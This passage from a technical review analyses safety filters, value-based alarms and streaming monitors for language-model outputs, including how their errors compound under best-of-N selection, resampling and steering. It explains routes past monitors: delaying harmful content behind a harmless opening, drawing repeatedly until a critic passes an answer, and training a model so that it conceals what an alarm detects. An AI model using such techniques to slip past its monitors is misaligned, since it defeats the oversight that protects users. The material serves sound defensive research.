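An unsafe answer can be returned because no safe answer passed the filter, or because it outscored the safe ones that did. At N = 256, 1.6% of returned answers were unsafe for the first reason with either reward model, while 11.7% with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork were unsafe for the second. The difference between the reward models therefore comes entirely from how they ranked the same answers. As N grew, unsafe answers with no safe competitor became rarer, but the total share of unsafe answers returned with Beaver still rose, so greater exposure to the filter's mistakes cannot explain the increase.

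A second filter, Google's ShieldGemma, showed the same pattern with Beaver's ranking, though the overall increase was smaller. GPT-5-mini, which scored answers for quality and safety together, gave lower scores as N grew, while Beaver's scores rose.

The rate rose from 9.1% to 13.4%, far short of the near-certain failure in the simulation. The prompts were all attempts to obtain harmful answers, so these rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use. Skywork's result shows that a good reward model can make a filtered system safer as N grows, at least up to 256. This may not hold at larger N, where the outcome depends on rarer answers with higher scores.

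### Limiting how far selection can go

One remedy is to stop the ranking from concentrating on a few answers. Wachi and colleagues adapt the pessimistic method of Huang and colleagues into constrained pessimistic sampling, which considers only answers that pass the filter. It starts with the base model's probabilities, rescaled over those answers, and clips reward scores to a fixed range so that one extreme score cannot dominate. As in the original method, a larger β spreads the choice more evenly.

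Let κ be the unsafe share of the admitted answers before any ranking. For any selection method, let C be the average, over the answers it returns, of how many times more likely it has made them than they were among the admitted answers. The probability of returning an unsafe answer then differs from κ by no more than

√((C − 1) κ (1 − κ)).

For constrained pessimistic sampling, C is at most 1 plus the width of the clipped range divided by β, and this limit does not depend on N, the number of answers the system draws. With κ = 2.5% and C = 2, the unsafe share is at most about 18%, which is well below 100% but still a sevenfold increase.

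At C = 1, the system ignores the reward scores and returns an unsafe answer with probability κ. The method works from the filter's verdicts and cannot tell which admitted answers are mistakes, so it has no means of removing them. Only a better filter lowers κ. Wachi and colleagues show that κ is at most

(filter error)² / (b² × pass rate),

where the filter error is its root-mean-square error on the base model's answers and b is its threshold. With an error of 0.1 and a threshold of 0.95, this limit is about 3% if 40% of answers pass, but 55% if only 2% pass. A filter with a good average record can therefore leave a badly contaminated pool on the prompts where it rejects nearly everything.

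Limiting how heavily selection concentrates on high-scoring answers can also discard useful information. In the simulation, constrained pessimistic sampling greatly reduced the damage, and with Beaver it kept the unsafe share closer to the random-choice level. With Skywork at N = 256, it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% when taking the highest score. Skywork's highest scores mostly went to safe answers, so weakening the selection increased the unsafe share.

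### Filters inside a search

These results assume that the N answers are drawn independently from the same model, so they don't cover beam search or Monte Carlo tree search, where earlier scores determine which text the model extends. Wachi and colleagues suggest that repeated steering towards high scores may amplify a filter's errors more strongly, but they don't prove or measure this.

*Saffron-1* uses a learned safety reward model to guide a tree search, and reports that the success rate of jailbreak attacks fell from 66% to 17.5%. InferenceGuard filters and ranks candidates at every block. If its critic wrongly admits a harmful opening with a high predicted reward, that opening can permanently displace the safe ones after the first 32 tokens. InferenceGuard's published results can't show how often this happens, because the same cost model constrained the search and judged the answers.

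## A falling value estimate as a warning of harmful output

A critic can also monitor an answer without steering it. It scores each new prefix as the base model writes, and if the scores are poor, the system alerts an operator, who can stop the answer, replace it or pass it to a person. Let V be the exact probability that the answer will end safely if the base model continues from the current prefix. This is the prefix's value when a safe answer earns a reward of 1 and an unsafe one earns 0.

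### Why the exact value has no trend

Under ordinary sampling, the expected next value equals the present value, whatever has happened so far. This follows from the definition of value, and mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale.

Earlier falls therefore do not predict further falls. If V has dropped from 0.9 to 0.5, its expected next value is 0.5. If such answers tended to keep getting worse, fewer than half would end safely, and the exact value would already be below 0.5. So each fall comes from new information in the latest token, which must be one that the base model writes more often in answers that end badly than in those that end well.

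This is true only across all answers to a prompt. V drifts up to 1 among answers that end safely and down to 0 among those that end unsafely.

### A limit on false alarms

The simplest alarm fires when V falls below a threshold c. Einbinder and colleagues, whose value-filtered decoding uses the same threshold to reject tokens, prove a limit on how often this happens to answers that would have ended safely. Their proof follows the ratio

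S = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p),

where p is the prompt's safe rate, or the value of V before the first token. S measures how much the odds of an unsafe ending have grown since the start. By Bayes' rule, it also equals the probability of the text so far among unsafe answers, divided by its probability among safe answers.

Among safe answers, S is a martingale. Each new token multiplies S by the token's probability among unsafe answers divided by its probability among safe ones. Averaging this factor over safe answers cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the tokens' probabilities among unsafe answers, which is 1.

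Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, then gives the limit. If a martingale starts at 1 and never becomes negative, its chance of ever reaching a level L is at most 1/L. A gambler who enters a fair game with one coin can't have more than a 1 in 36 chance of ever holding 36 coins, because stopping there would otherwise be profitable on average. V is below c exactly when S is above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the share of safe answers that ever dip below c is at most

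c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

With p = 0.9 and c = 0.2, this is 0.25 × 0.111, or 2.8%.

Counting answers gives the same figure. Of 1,000 answers to this prompt, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. All 100 unsafe answers trigger the alarm, because V ends at 0 for each of them. Whenever the alarm fires, the chance of a safe ending is below 20%, so less than a fifth of all alarms are false. With 100 true alarms, there are fewer than 25 false ones, which is under 2.8% of the 900 safe answers. If the values are exact, this limit holds for answers of any length, even when the system checks after every token.

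The count also applies to a mixture of prompts. If 99.9% of all answers are safe, at most 0.025% of the safe ones trigger an alarm at c = 0.2. However, these false alarms occur mostly on risky prompts. For a prompt whose answers are safe 50% of the time, the limit is 25% of the safe answers.

### Level, drop and accumulated evidence

The alarm catches every unsafe answer, but it may do so too late. Suppose someone asks for the maximum dose of a medicine, and the model gives the right number 90% of the time. If nothing earlier in the answer indicates which number is coming, V stays at 0.9 until the model writes it. A wrong number then drops V to 0, so the alarm fires on the token that does the harm. A better critic would not help, because the answer did have a 90% chance of being safe up to that point. Early warning is possible only when the text before the harm differs from the text before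 safe endings, as when an answer to a dangerous request opens with "Sure, here is how".

Harm can also be likely from the start. If a jailbreak produces unsafe answers 95% of the time, V begins at 0.05 and has almost no room to fall, so an alarm triggered only by a large drop never fires.

The next table compares three alarms that behave identically for a prompt with a safe rate of 0.9. The level alarm fires when V is below 0.2. The drop alarm fires when V is more than 0.7 below its starting value. The evidence alarm fires when S exceeds 36. Each cell gives the value of V below which the alarm fires and, in brackets, the largest share of safe answers that could trigger it.

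| Safe rate of the prompt | Level alarm | Drop alarm | Evidence alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.20 (0.3%) | 0.29 (0.4%) | 0.73 (2.8%) |
| 0.90 | 0.20 (2.8%) | 0.20 (2.8%) | 0.20 (2.8%) |
| 0.50 | 0.20 (25%) | never fires | 0.027 (2.8%) |
| 0.05 | fires at once (100%) | never fires | 0.0015 (2.8%) |

The evidence alarm protects safe answers equally on every prompt, but on the riskiest prompts it does not go off until harm is almost certain. Only the level alarm responds to a prompt that is dangerous from the start, so it is better for preventing harm when the values are exact. A sharp drop still helps locate the passage that made harm more likely.

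One can also measure the drop from the highest value so far, which catches answers that improve before they deteriorate. After a fall of 0.7 from any peak, V is at most 0.3, so the limit for a level alarm at 0.3 applies, which is 4.8% for a safe rate of 0.9.

### What a learned critic breaks

A learned critic's estimates need not form a martingale. They might fall whenever an answer mentions poison and recover once the text turns out to be first-aid advice. Random errors can also cause false alarms at any token. If each token of a safe answer has an independent 0.1% chance of an error large enough to trigger the alarm, about 39% of safe answers with 500 tokens will trigger it. The estimate may also stay high on an unsafe answer, so unsafe answers are no longer guaranteed to trigger the alarm.

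Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, measured how much repeated checks increase false alarms. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to classify complete answers as harmful or benign. The model wrongly flagged 6.7% of benign answers when it judged each answer once, at the end, and 36.8% when it judged the text after every token. Part of the increase may have arisen because the model was judging fragments after training only on complete answers.

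A falling score can still raise a false alarm when the critic's probabilities are accurate on average. Even if 20% of all prefixes with a score of 0.2 end safely, an alarm responds to the lowest of many scores in an answer. That score is more likely than the others to be too low, just as the highest of several estimates is more likely to be too high (the winner's curse).

The alternative is to calibrate the alarm itself. Einbinder and colleagues do this with a set of safe answers that they kept out of the critic's training:

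1. The base model writes the answers without steering, and a judge confirms that they are safe.
2. The critic scores every prefix, and the procedure records the lowest score in each answer.
3. The procedure sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these lowest scores fall below it.

With 199 safe answers and a target of 5%, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of the recorded scores. A new safe answer is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of falling below the threshold is at most 10 in 200.

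This guarantee holds for any scorer, but a useless one gets a threshold so low that the alarm misses most harm. The guarantee requires new answers to resemble the calibration answers, with the same mix of prompts, the same base model and no steering. It is also an average, so safe answers to alarming-looking prompts may trigger the alarm far more than 5% of the time. In Einbinder and colleagues' experiments, the measured rate of false interventions closely followed the target. Here again, an answer counts as safe if their Llama judge rated it safe.

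### E-valuator and the history of scores

With exact values, the latest V contains everything the text reveals about the ending. With a learned critic, earlier scores can add information, for example by showing whether a low score is a blip or part of a steady decline. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, use the whole sequence of scores to predict whether an AI agent will fail at its task. A verifier, meaning any model that scores the agent's progress, gives a score after each action. The method then computes

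M = probability of these scores among failed runs / probability of these scores among successful runs.

This is the ratio S, computed from scores instead of text. If the probabilities were exact, M would be a martingale among successful runs, so by Ville's inequality, an alarm raised when M reaches 1/α would have a false-alarm rate of at most α. Sadhuka and colleagues also prove that, on failed runs, the logarithm of M grows on average at least as fast as that of any other valid measure of this kind.

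The exact probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates M with a simple classifier for each step, which predicts success from the scores so far. Suppose 60% of all runs succeed, but the classifier gives the current run a 20% chance. The odds of failure have risen sixfold, from 0.67 to 4, so M is 6. At α = 10%, the theoretical threshold is 10, so the run would continue.

Because the estimated M is no longer an exact martingale, the threshold comes from separate calibration runs. The procedure records the highest M in each successful run and picks a threshold near the top of these values. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the resulting false-alarm rate is at most α. Einbinder and colleagues' procedure guarantees this rate only on average over calibration samples. With α = 9% and δ = 1%, the stricter guarantee requires at least 49 successful runs, and with fewer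 the alarm never fires.

The tests used three mathematics datasets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering datasets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). Two of the three agents, Aviary and Octotools, used tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 judged their chance of success after each tool call. The third agent, Claude Sonnet 4, reasoned step by step, with a process reward model as the verifier. Sadhuka and colleagues randomly split the data 50 times, using 20% for calibration each time.

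E-valuator kept false alarms within the permitted rate on all six datasets, unlike a method that adjusts the verifier's scores to be accurate probabilities and uses α as the threshold. The table shows results for HotpotQA with a permitted false-alarm rate of 40%.

| Alarm | Successful runs flagged (%) | Failed runs flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score below 0.4 | 60 | 84 |
| Estimated M, theoretical threshold | 41 | 84 |
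| Estimated M, calibrated threshold (E-valuator) | 31 | 78 |
| Verifier's score, calibrated threshold | 12 | 36 |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failures as the calibrated alarm on single scores, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms. Some of its advantage comes from using more of the permitted false-alarm rate, so these two results alone do not show that the history of scores distinguishes failing runs from successful ones better. On MATH at α = 30%, E-valuator stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while every competing method took at least 6.8.

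Stopping flagged runs saves tokens but loses some correct answers. On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the original 381,804 tokens, and accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. The alarms based on the verifier's score needed more than 98% of the tokens for similar accuracy.

A falling value estimate predicts failure at the task, which is different from harm. An agent that competently follows a malicious instruction is succeeding at its task, so a verifier that measures progress might give it rising scores. Sadhuka and colleagues mention early detection of harmful runs only as a possible application. The same mathematics would work with a safety critic and safety labels, but the permitted false-alarm rate would have to be much lower. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, an alarm that flags 10% of safe answers produces about 100 false alarms for every harmful answer.

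### Estimating the value by sampling continuations

Researchers can estimate V for safety as they do for mathematics, by finishing a prefix many times. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) samples several continuations of a prefix, scores each completed answer with an existing safety classifier, and averages the scores. It then uses the averages as targets to train a model that forecasts risk during generation. A prefix gets a low risk target if most of its continuations are harmless, even if the particular answer in the training data ended badly, and a high one if it reliably leads to harm, even before any forbidden text appears.

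The continuations can come from a mixture of models. The targets then cover more kinds of ending, but they no longer reflect the behavior of any single model. As a result, even a perfect predictor of these targets may not be a martingale for the monitored model.

*ProbGuard* (2026) defines its risk score as the chance that the current state will lead to an unsafe full response, and estimates it as the share of sampled completions that a judge labels unsafe. Its prototype is meant to predict this chance from the language model's output probabilities, so that a system can stop a risky answer early.

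Sampling continuations for every live answer would take a great deal of compute. Drawing 20 continuations after each token of a 500-token answer, with 250 tokens left on average, means generating 2.5 million extra tokens. The estimates would still be rough, with a standard error of 0.09 at V = 0.2. If only one continuation in 1,000 is harmful, all 20 samples will be harmless 98% of the time.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) searches directly for harmful continuations. Its algorithm builds a tree of possible continuations and expands the branches that look most likely to become harmful. When a branch is already harmful, the algorithm adds its probability to a running total. The true chance of harm, as judged by the harm detector, is at least this total, and more computation can only raise the total. The method can therefore show that a prompt is risky,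 but a low total does not mean the prompt is safe.

These estimates can reveal risk that a single answer doesn't show. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (2026) argues that a model can refuse a request while giving a non-negligible probability to harmful continuations. A test that records one refusal shows only that this particular answer was safe, and V at the start of the answer might still be 0.8.

### Recognising harm that is already written

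Most deployed monitors classify whether an answer has become harmful as it streams, rather than estimating V. Under a jailbreak that works 95% of the time, a perfect forecaster would give a 95% risk before the first token, while a perfect classifier of harm so far would give 0 and then rise in most answers. Because this rise is predictable, Ville's inequality does not apply to the classifier's scores. Calibration on held-out safe answers still works, because it can use any kind of score.

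The training labels largely determine whether a monitor learns to forecast harm or to recognise it. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn to predict the label of the full response from each prefix. This is FUDGE's training method, and it produces a forecast. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Stream mixes the two approaches. Its developers sampled continuations from every prefix, found the earliest prefix whose continuations were mostly unsafe, and had a language model confirm it as the start of the harm. The HaloGuard 2.0 model is a recogniser, because its training labels mark every token before the first harmful passage as safe and every later token as unsafe.

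The Streaming Content Monitor of Li and colleagues also learns mainly from harmful text itself. They used a language model to find the harmful sentences in about 29,000 answers and labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful. Part of the training links these labels to a verdict on the whole answer. The monitor stops an answer after counting k harmful tokens. As k increases from 1 to 10, the share of correct alarms rises from about 84% to 98%, while the share of harmful answers caught falls from about 99% to 91%.

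On test data from the same collection, the largest version flagged 2.3% of benign answers and missed 2.8% of harmful ones. The monitor stopped harmful answers after 18% of their tokens on average. Some harmful words may already have appeared by then, because they were spread fairly evenly over the answers.

In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared where safety monitors raised alarms in 300 answers with where people marked the first explicitly risky token. The Streaming Content Monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream both tended to raise alarms before that token, which Fang and colleagues interpret as overreaction to keywords. Their own method sums 32 internal features of an existing safety classifier, chosen because they are more active on unsafe text. Its alarms were close to the human marks.

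They also found that the Streaming Content Monitor did much worse on outside data. Its average F1 for harmful answers was 74.5 on three sets of responses, compared with 97.2 on Li and colleagues' own test set. NExT-Guard averaged 84.3 on the three sets, but its lead came almost entirely from one of them, SafeRLHF. Qwen3Guard-Stream did better on BeaverTails.

An alarm that comes before the harm could be a correct forecast or a reaction to keywords, and its timing on harmful answers can't show which. Lenin and colleagues tested this with 332 matched pairs of answers. Both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, but only one becomes harmful partway through. Their first model fired a median of 40 tokens before the harm began, but its alarms depended largely on the prompt rather than the answer. It fired on both answers in 45.8% of pairs, on neither in 40.4%, and on only the harmful answer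 in 13.9%. It never fired on only the safe one.

The value estimator could rely too heavily on the prompt because 97.8% of the unsafe answers in its training data were harmful from the first token. It should take the prompt into account, since the prompt determines where V starts, but its score did not recover when the model went on to write a safe answer.

Lenin and colleagues then built 106,043 corrective examples, in which every safe answer had an unsafe counterpart and about half of the unsafe answers began harmlessly. They trained a copy of the model on these examples and averaged its weights with the original's. On six public benchmarks, this reduced false alarms from 23.0% to 14.3% of safe answers, and missed harm from 30.2% to 19.5%. Many of the safe answers in these benchmarks deal with sensitive topics, so the false-alarm rate in ordinary use should be lower. But in an earlier round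 of the work, the averaged model detected 47.6% of mid-answer turns to harm, compared with 72.6% for the corrective model alone.

A recogniser cannot warn of harm before it appears in the text, but the system can withhold text from the user until the recogniser has checked it. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks each sentence while the language model writes the next, and shows the user only sentences that have passed. Across five benchmarks, it flagged 90.5% of unsafe answers within their first two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe answers at some point. The table compares it with other models on two of the benchmarks. "Early" is the percentage of unsafe answers flagged within two sentences, and "false" is the percentage of safe answers ever flagged.

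| Monitor | WildGuardTest, early | WildGuardTest, false | Safe-RLHF, early | Safe-RLHF, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard | 88.7 | 4.5 | 98.3 | 15.2 |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (8B) | 52.8 | 4.0 | 92.0 | 15.3 |
| WildGuard (7B) | 71.5 | 11.0 | 95.1 | 26.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 63.0 | 14.8 | 85.1 | 15.2 |
| GPT-5.5, without special training | 39.4 | 16.3 | 93.5 | 29.3 |

On WildGuardTest, SentGuard has a large lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream at a similar false-alarm rate. On Safe-RLHF, even GPT-5.5 flagged most unsafe answers within two sentences, which suggests that many of them are harmful almost immediately. The measure counts sentences from the start of the answer rather than from the start of the harm, so a monitor that judged only the prompt could also score well.

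### How much the opening of an answer reveals

In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) measured how well classifiers predict harm from the first part of an answer. They gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and a language model judged whether each of the 41,944 answers complied with a malicious request. Only 3.66% did, although about half of the prompts were labeled malicious.

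Whether a prompt drew a harmful answer depended heavily on the model. Of the 509 prompts that drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models, only 18 drew one from all of them. The same prompt can therefore start with a very different V for different models, so an alarm calibrated on one model may not suit another.

Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers on complete answers and tested them on prefixes of increasing length. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises the share of alarms that are correct as the classifier catches more of the harm. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.04 here. The best classifier, a retrained Llama Guard 3, scored 0.05 from the prompt alone, about 0.78 after 30% of the answer, and 0.885 after all of it. All five reached roughly 85% to 95% of their final performance after 30%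 of the answer, and four of them had made most of their gain after 10%.

This fits the idea that the first words of a response often show whether a model is complying or refusing. The warning may still come too late, since the first third of a harmful answer may already contain dangerous instructions. An attacker could also ask for a harmless opening and delay the harmful content, as Mishra and colleagues acknowledge.

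Given complete answers, the retrained Llama Guard flagged 87.6% of the harmful ones, and 74.9% of the answers it flagged were harmful. That works out to false alarms on about 1.1% of safe answers. A live monitor would check several prefixes of each answer, and each check would add another chance of a false alarm. Mishra and colleagues did not run such a monitor from start to finish, so they did not report how many safe answers it would stop or how much harmful text would appear before it raised an alarm.

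## Whether the warning survives steering by the same critic

The limits on false alarms in the previous section assume that the base model writes without steering. Suppose an operator uses the same safety critic both to steer the text and to raise an alarm when the score falls. Steering removes the continuations that the critic scores low, so the harmful text that remains is mostly text that the critic overrates. An alarm based on the same score is least likely to fire on that text.

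Value-filtered decoding is the extreme case. If the filter rejects every token with an estimate below 0.4, an alarm set at 0.4 can fire only when every sampled candidate is below 0.4 and the filter keeps the best one. Otherwise the alarm cannot fire, even if the text is harmful.

Steering may still be worthwhile. In ten simulated settings, Einbinder and colleagues found that filtering raised the average true value even when an adversary chose the critic's errors within a fixed limit. So steering can make harmful answers rarer while making those that remain harder for the critic to detect.

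### Drawing again until an answer passes

Suppose a jailbreak makes every answer unsafe, and the critic wrongly passes 5% of these answers, independently of one another. If the system draws one answer and refuses whenever the critic rejects it, an unsafe answer reaches the user 5% of the time. If the system draws again after each rejection, up to 20 times, the chance that something passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

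An answer passes only if the critic scores it well, so an alarm based on that same score adds nothing. Rerunning a slightly random critic is also a weak check because, as *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) points out, repeated calls on the same candidate are not independent.

A false-pass rate of 5% is within the range that researchers have measured for mathematics. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, cites 2.0% for one learned verifier and 33.6% for another, on different tests. At 2.0%, a verifier would pass at least one of 20 independent wrong answers 33% of the time, and at 33.6% it would almost always pass at least one.

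Resampling also makes the user more likely to receive an unsafe answer when some answers are safe. Suppose 10% are, and the critic passes 90% of the safe answers and 5% of the unsafe ones. A third of the answers that pass are then unsafe, however many the system draws. With one draw, the user receives an unsafe answer 4.5% of the time and a safe one 9% of the time. With up to 20 draws, these figures rise to 31.5% and 63%.

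Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same ceiling for programs checked by incomplete unit tests. When they assigned a penalty to wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even with free compute. If the penalty exceeded the value of a correct program, the best number could be zero.

Errors that candidates share lower the 64% figure. If the critic passes either all or none of the unsafe answers to a given prompt, the figure stays at 5% however many answers are drawn. In an intermediate case, the critic passes half of the unsafe answers to one jailbreak prompt in ten and none of those to the other nine. The average is still 5%, but with 20 draws an unsafe answer gets through on about 10% of prompts. Failure is almost certain on those prompts, and anyone who finds one can reuse it.

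In this intermediate case, the critic's errors on two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.47. Xin (2026) measured a similar correlation, 0.53, in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, which compared eight answers to each of about 25,000 mathematics prompts. At a correlation of 0.53, the eight answers provide about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. Xin studied rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so Xin's result is only a rough guide to a safety critic's false passes.

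### Why the score rises under steering

Under ordinary sampling, the expected next value equals the present one. Steering changes this. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026), a paper on forcing output to follow a grammar, derives the rule for generating only text that ends successfully:

new probability = base probability × V(next prefix) / V(current prefix).

This is the FUDGE rule with exact values. Averaging the next value under these new probabilities gives

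V(current prefix) + (variance of the next value) / V(current prefix),

with the variance taken under the base model. The second term is never negative, so the value drifts upwards. In the nosebleed example, the expected value after the next token is 0.50 instead of 0.36.

With exact values, this drift is harmless. The steered model writes only answers that would have ended safely, so every alarm is false. With a learned critic, the score can drift upwards without a gain in safety. Suppose two possible next sentences are equally likely and each has a true value of 0.5, but the critic scores them 0.8 and 0.2. Steering by the rule above picks the first sentence 80% of the time. The average score rises from 0.5 to 0.68, while the true value stays at 0.5.

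Some methods are designed to produce this drift. *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) chooses each step to increase the estimated quality of the text as much as possible.

The drift also makes thresholds calibrated on unsteered answers less reliable. Steered answers will usually have higher minimum scores, so the alarm will probably fire less often on both safe and harmful answers. An operator could easily mistake the lack of alarms for evidence of safety. E-valuator also depends on calibration, because its threshold comes from runs that must resemble the ones it monitors. Sadhuka and colleagues suggest using it in future to resample bad runs. The alarm would then help determine which runs are kept, and the original threshold would no longer guarantee its false-alarm rate.

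### Calibrating on whole searches

A threshold can remain valid under selection if the calibration data went through the same selection. Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026), in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*, develop this idea for a loop in which a generator makes a proposal, a cheap verifier scores it, and the generator uses the score to make its next proposal. Only an expensive judge can tell whether a proposal is correct, and it is not available during the search. The method therefore learns from complete past searches in which the expensive judge labelled every proposal:

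1. In each round, the method estimates a ratio L, which is how much more common the latest scores are among correct proposals than among wrong ones in the same round of past searches.
2. It compares L with the ratios of the n wrong proposals from that round, using E = (n + 1) × L / (L + sum of the n ratios). If the new proposal is wrong, it is one more draw from the same pool, so E averages at most 1. A large E is evidence that the proposal is correct.
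3. It accepts the proposal if E is large enough. In a search of T rounds with a permitted error rate α, one proposal on its own needs an E of at least T / (αλ). The requirement is lower when several proposals qualify together.
4. The setting λ = 1 is valid but strict. A second set of labelled searches shows how far λ can rise.

With 50 rounds, α = 10% and λ = 1, a single proposal needs an E of 500. This is impossible with 100 past searches, because E cannot exceed n + 1, which is 101. At λ = 16, an E of about 31 is enough.

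Choosing λ is difficult because a looser rule admits more correct proposals as well as more incorrect ones, so the error rate can rise or fall. The method picks the largest λ that is acceptable for every way the new search's error rate could vary with λ. If there is no such λ, it accepts no proposals.

The guarantee is that the expected share of wrong proposals among those accepted is at most α, whenever the search stops, up to a chosen number of acceptances. This holds however the generator responds to the scores, but the new search must come from the same distribution as the past ones, which means the same generator, verifier and mix of tasks. The theory covers a single sequence of proposals, and Hegazy and colleagues leave searches that branch and prune, such as beam search, to future work.

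The guarantee is weaker for safety than it sounds, for two reasons. A search that accepts nothing counts as having no error, so if α is 10% and only 20% of searches accept anything, half of the searches that do could accept a wrong answer. The guarantee also covers only the average error over tasks, so the method could fail every time on a rare kind of jailbreak without the average exceeding α.

The synthetic test has ten points on a circle, one of which is the hidden target. In each of 50 rounds, the generator draws 12 positions near its current one and moves to one with probability proportional to its score. A position is correct if it is closer to the target than to any other point. The verifier gives extra reward near the target at first, then gradually shifts this bonus to a neighbouring point. The generator can therefore keep getting high scores while moving to the wrong place.

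At α = 10%, the average error rate was 8.2%, and with λ fixed at 1 it was far lower. The method can handle the shift because it compares scores within each round, so it can adjust for a high score meaning less in round 40 than in round 2. The set-up is stylised because the verifier changes on a schedule, whereas a critic that steers text normally stays fixed while the search moves towards text that it scores wrongly.

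The other test designed proteins around a fixed fragment. Each search ran for 30 rounds, and in every round after the first, half of the candidates continued from the previous round's winner. The verifier relied on the structure predictor ESMFold, and AlphaFold 3, which takes more compute, supplied the labels. Across 300 searches for each of two generators, the error rate and the number of accepted designs both rose with the permitted α. The error rate hardly depended on whether the search stopped after 1, 5 or 10 acceptances. Neither experiment involved generating text, so the method's value for steered text is untested.

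### Recalibrating the alarm on steered answers

An operator can apply the same principle to a simple alarm by generating steered answers, having an independent judge label them, and setting the threshold from the lowest scores of the safe ones. This restores the limit on false alarms as long as the steering and the mix of prompts stay the same. But a new threshold cannot make the score better at separating safe answers from harmful ones. If safe and harmful steered answers have similar scores, an alarm that flags 5% of the safe ones will flag only about 5% of the harmful ones.

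The main drawback is the amount of labelling. Setting the threshold takes a few hundred safe answers, but measuring how much harm the alarm misses requires harmful ones, which should be rare after steering. If one steered answer in 1,000 is harmful, the operator must label about 100,000 answers to find 100 harmful ones, and must repeat the work after changing the critic, the steering strength or the number of candidates. People who know how a monitor works may also adapt their requests to avoid it. Training the base model against the alarm can also teach the model to conceal what the alarm detects.

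### A second critic outside the search

Another option is to steer with one critic and monitor with another. This works to the extent that the two make different mistakes. Suppose they miss shares p₁ and p₂ of unsafe answers, and their misses have correlation ρ. The share that both miss is then

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)),

a formula that Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply to stacked safety filters. If each critic misses 5% and their errors are independent, both miss 0.25%.

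The two critics' errors are unlikely to be independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine language models from seven families on judging how two sentences relate, against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. If the critics' errors were equally correlated, 2.1% of unsafe answers would get past both, and the second critic would miss 42% of those that the first wrongly passed. In the example with 20 draws, an unsafe answer would get past both critics 27% of the time, compared with 3% if their errors were independent.

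This holds only if a rejection by the second critic ends the request. If the system draws again instead, the second critic becomes part of the search, and the 27% rises to 35% over the same 20 draws. Adding more critics brings little benefit. Kohli estimates that the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes, and the best single judge did about as well as the whole panel, or better.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, provides evidence from safety monitoring, where the target model's own refusals determine which requests get answered. Karne wrote 647 harmful requests in indirect, direct and blunt versions. The model, Gemma-4-31B-IT, answered 340 of the indirect versions at least once in eight attempts, but only 12 of the blunt ones. Seven monitors, each set to flag 1% of harmless prompts, were 1.1 to 6.4 times as likely to catch the indirect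 requests Gemma refused as the ones it answered.

Gemma refused 344 requests in blunt form but answered them in a softer one. The best monitor missed 153 of these and the worst missed 321. Fifteen of the 21 pairs of monitors missed requests together more often than they would have if their errors were independent. Under the same overall limit on false alarms, all seven monitors combined missed 184, more than the best one alone. These monitors checked only the request, so one that also checks the answer might do better.

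Karne attributes the overlap to a shared tendency to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Fine-tuning one monitor on requests worded in all three ways, together with harmless examples, raised its detection rate from 24% to 89% on requests that the model answered. Developers can therefore reduce a shared blind spot once they know what it is.

A judge can become less sensitive even if it plays no part in the selection. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to place a cube in a tray, using only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes. A vision-language model judged each attempt from a camera image, but its verdicts did not affect the training. The table compares the untrained and trained robots. A "hover" is a failed attempt in which the arm still holds the cube above the tray's floor.

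| Measure | Untrained (%) | Trained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8 | 97.0 |
| Attempts ending in a hover | 15.9 | 1.8 |
| Hovers that the judge accepted as successes | 31.1 | 50.0 |
| Attempts ending in an accepted hover | 5.0 | 0.9 |

The trained robot's remaining hovers were more often below the tray's rim, which can hide the gap under the cube from the camera. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training made undetected failures much rarer overall, but the remaining failures were harder for the judge to detect. This central result comes from one judge and one simulated task. It suggests that an operator should track the number of undetected failures and the share of failures that the monitor misses, and should recalibrate even a separate monitor on steered output.

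Giving the judge different evidence may help more than making its acceptance rule stricter. In related experiments, Guan and colleagues let the judge choose the training data. In the setting where this worked worst, asking the same judge about a second camera view raised the robot's final success rate from 75.6% to 94.0%. In another setting, a much stricter acceptance threshold lowered the success rate from 91.4% to 72.8% because it also discarded successful attempts that were useful for training.

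### Fresh continuations from the base model

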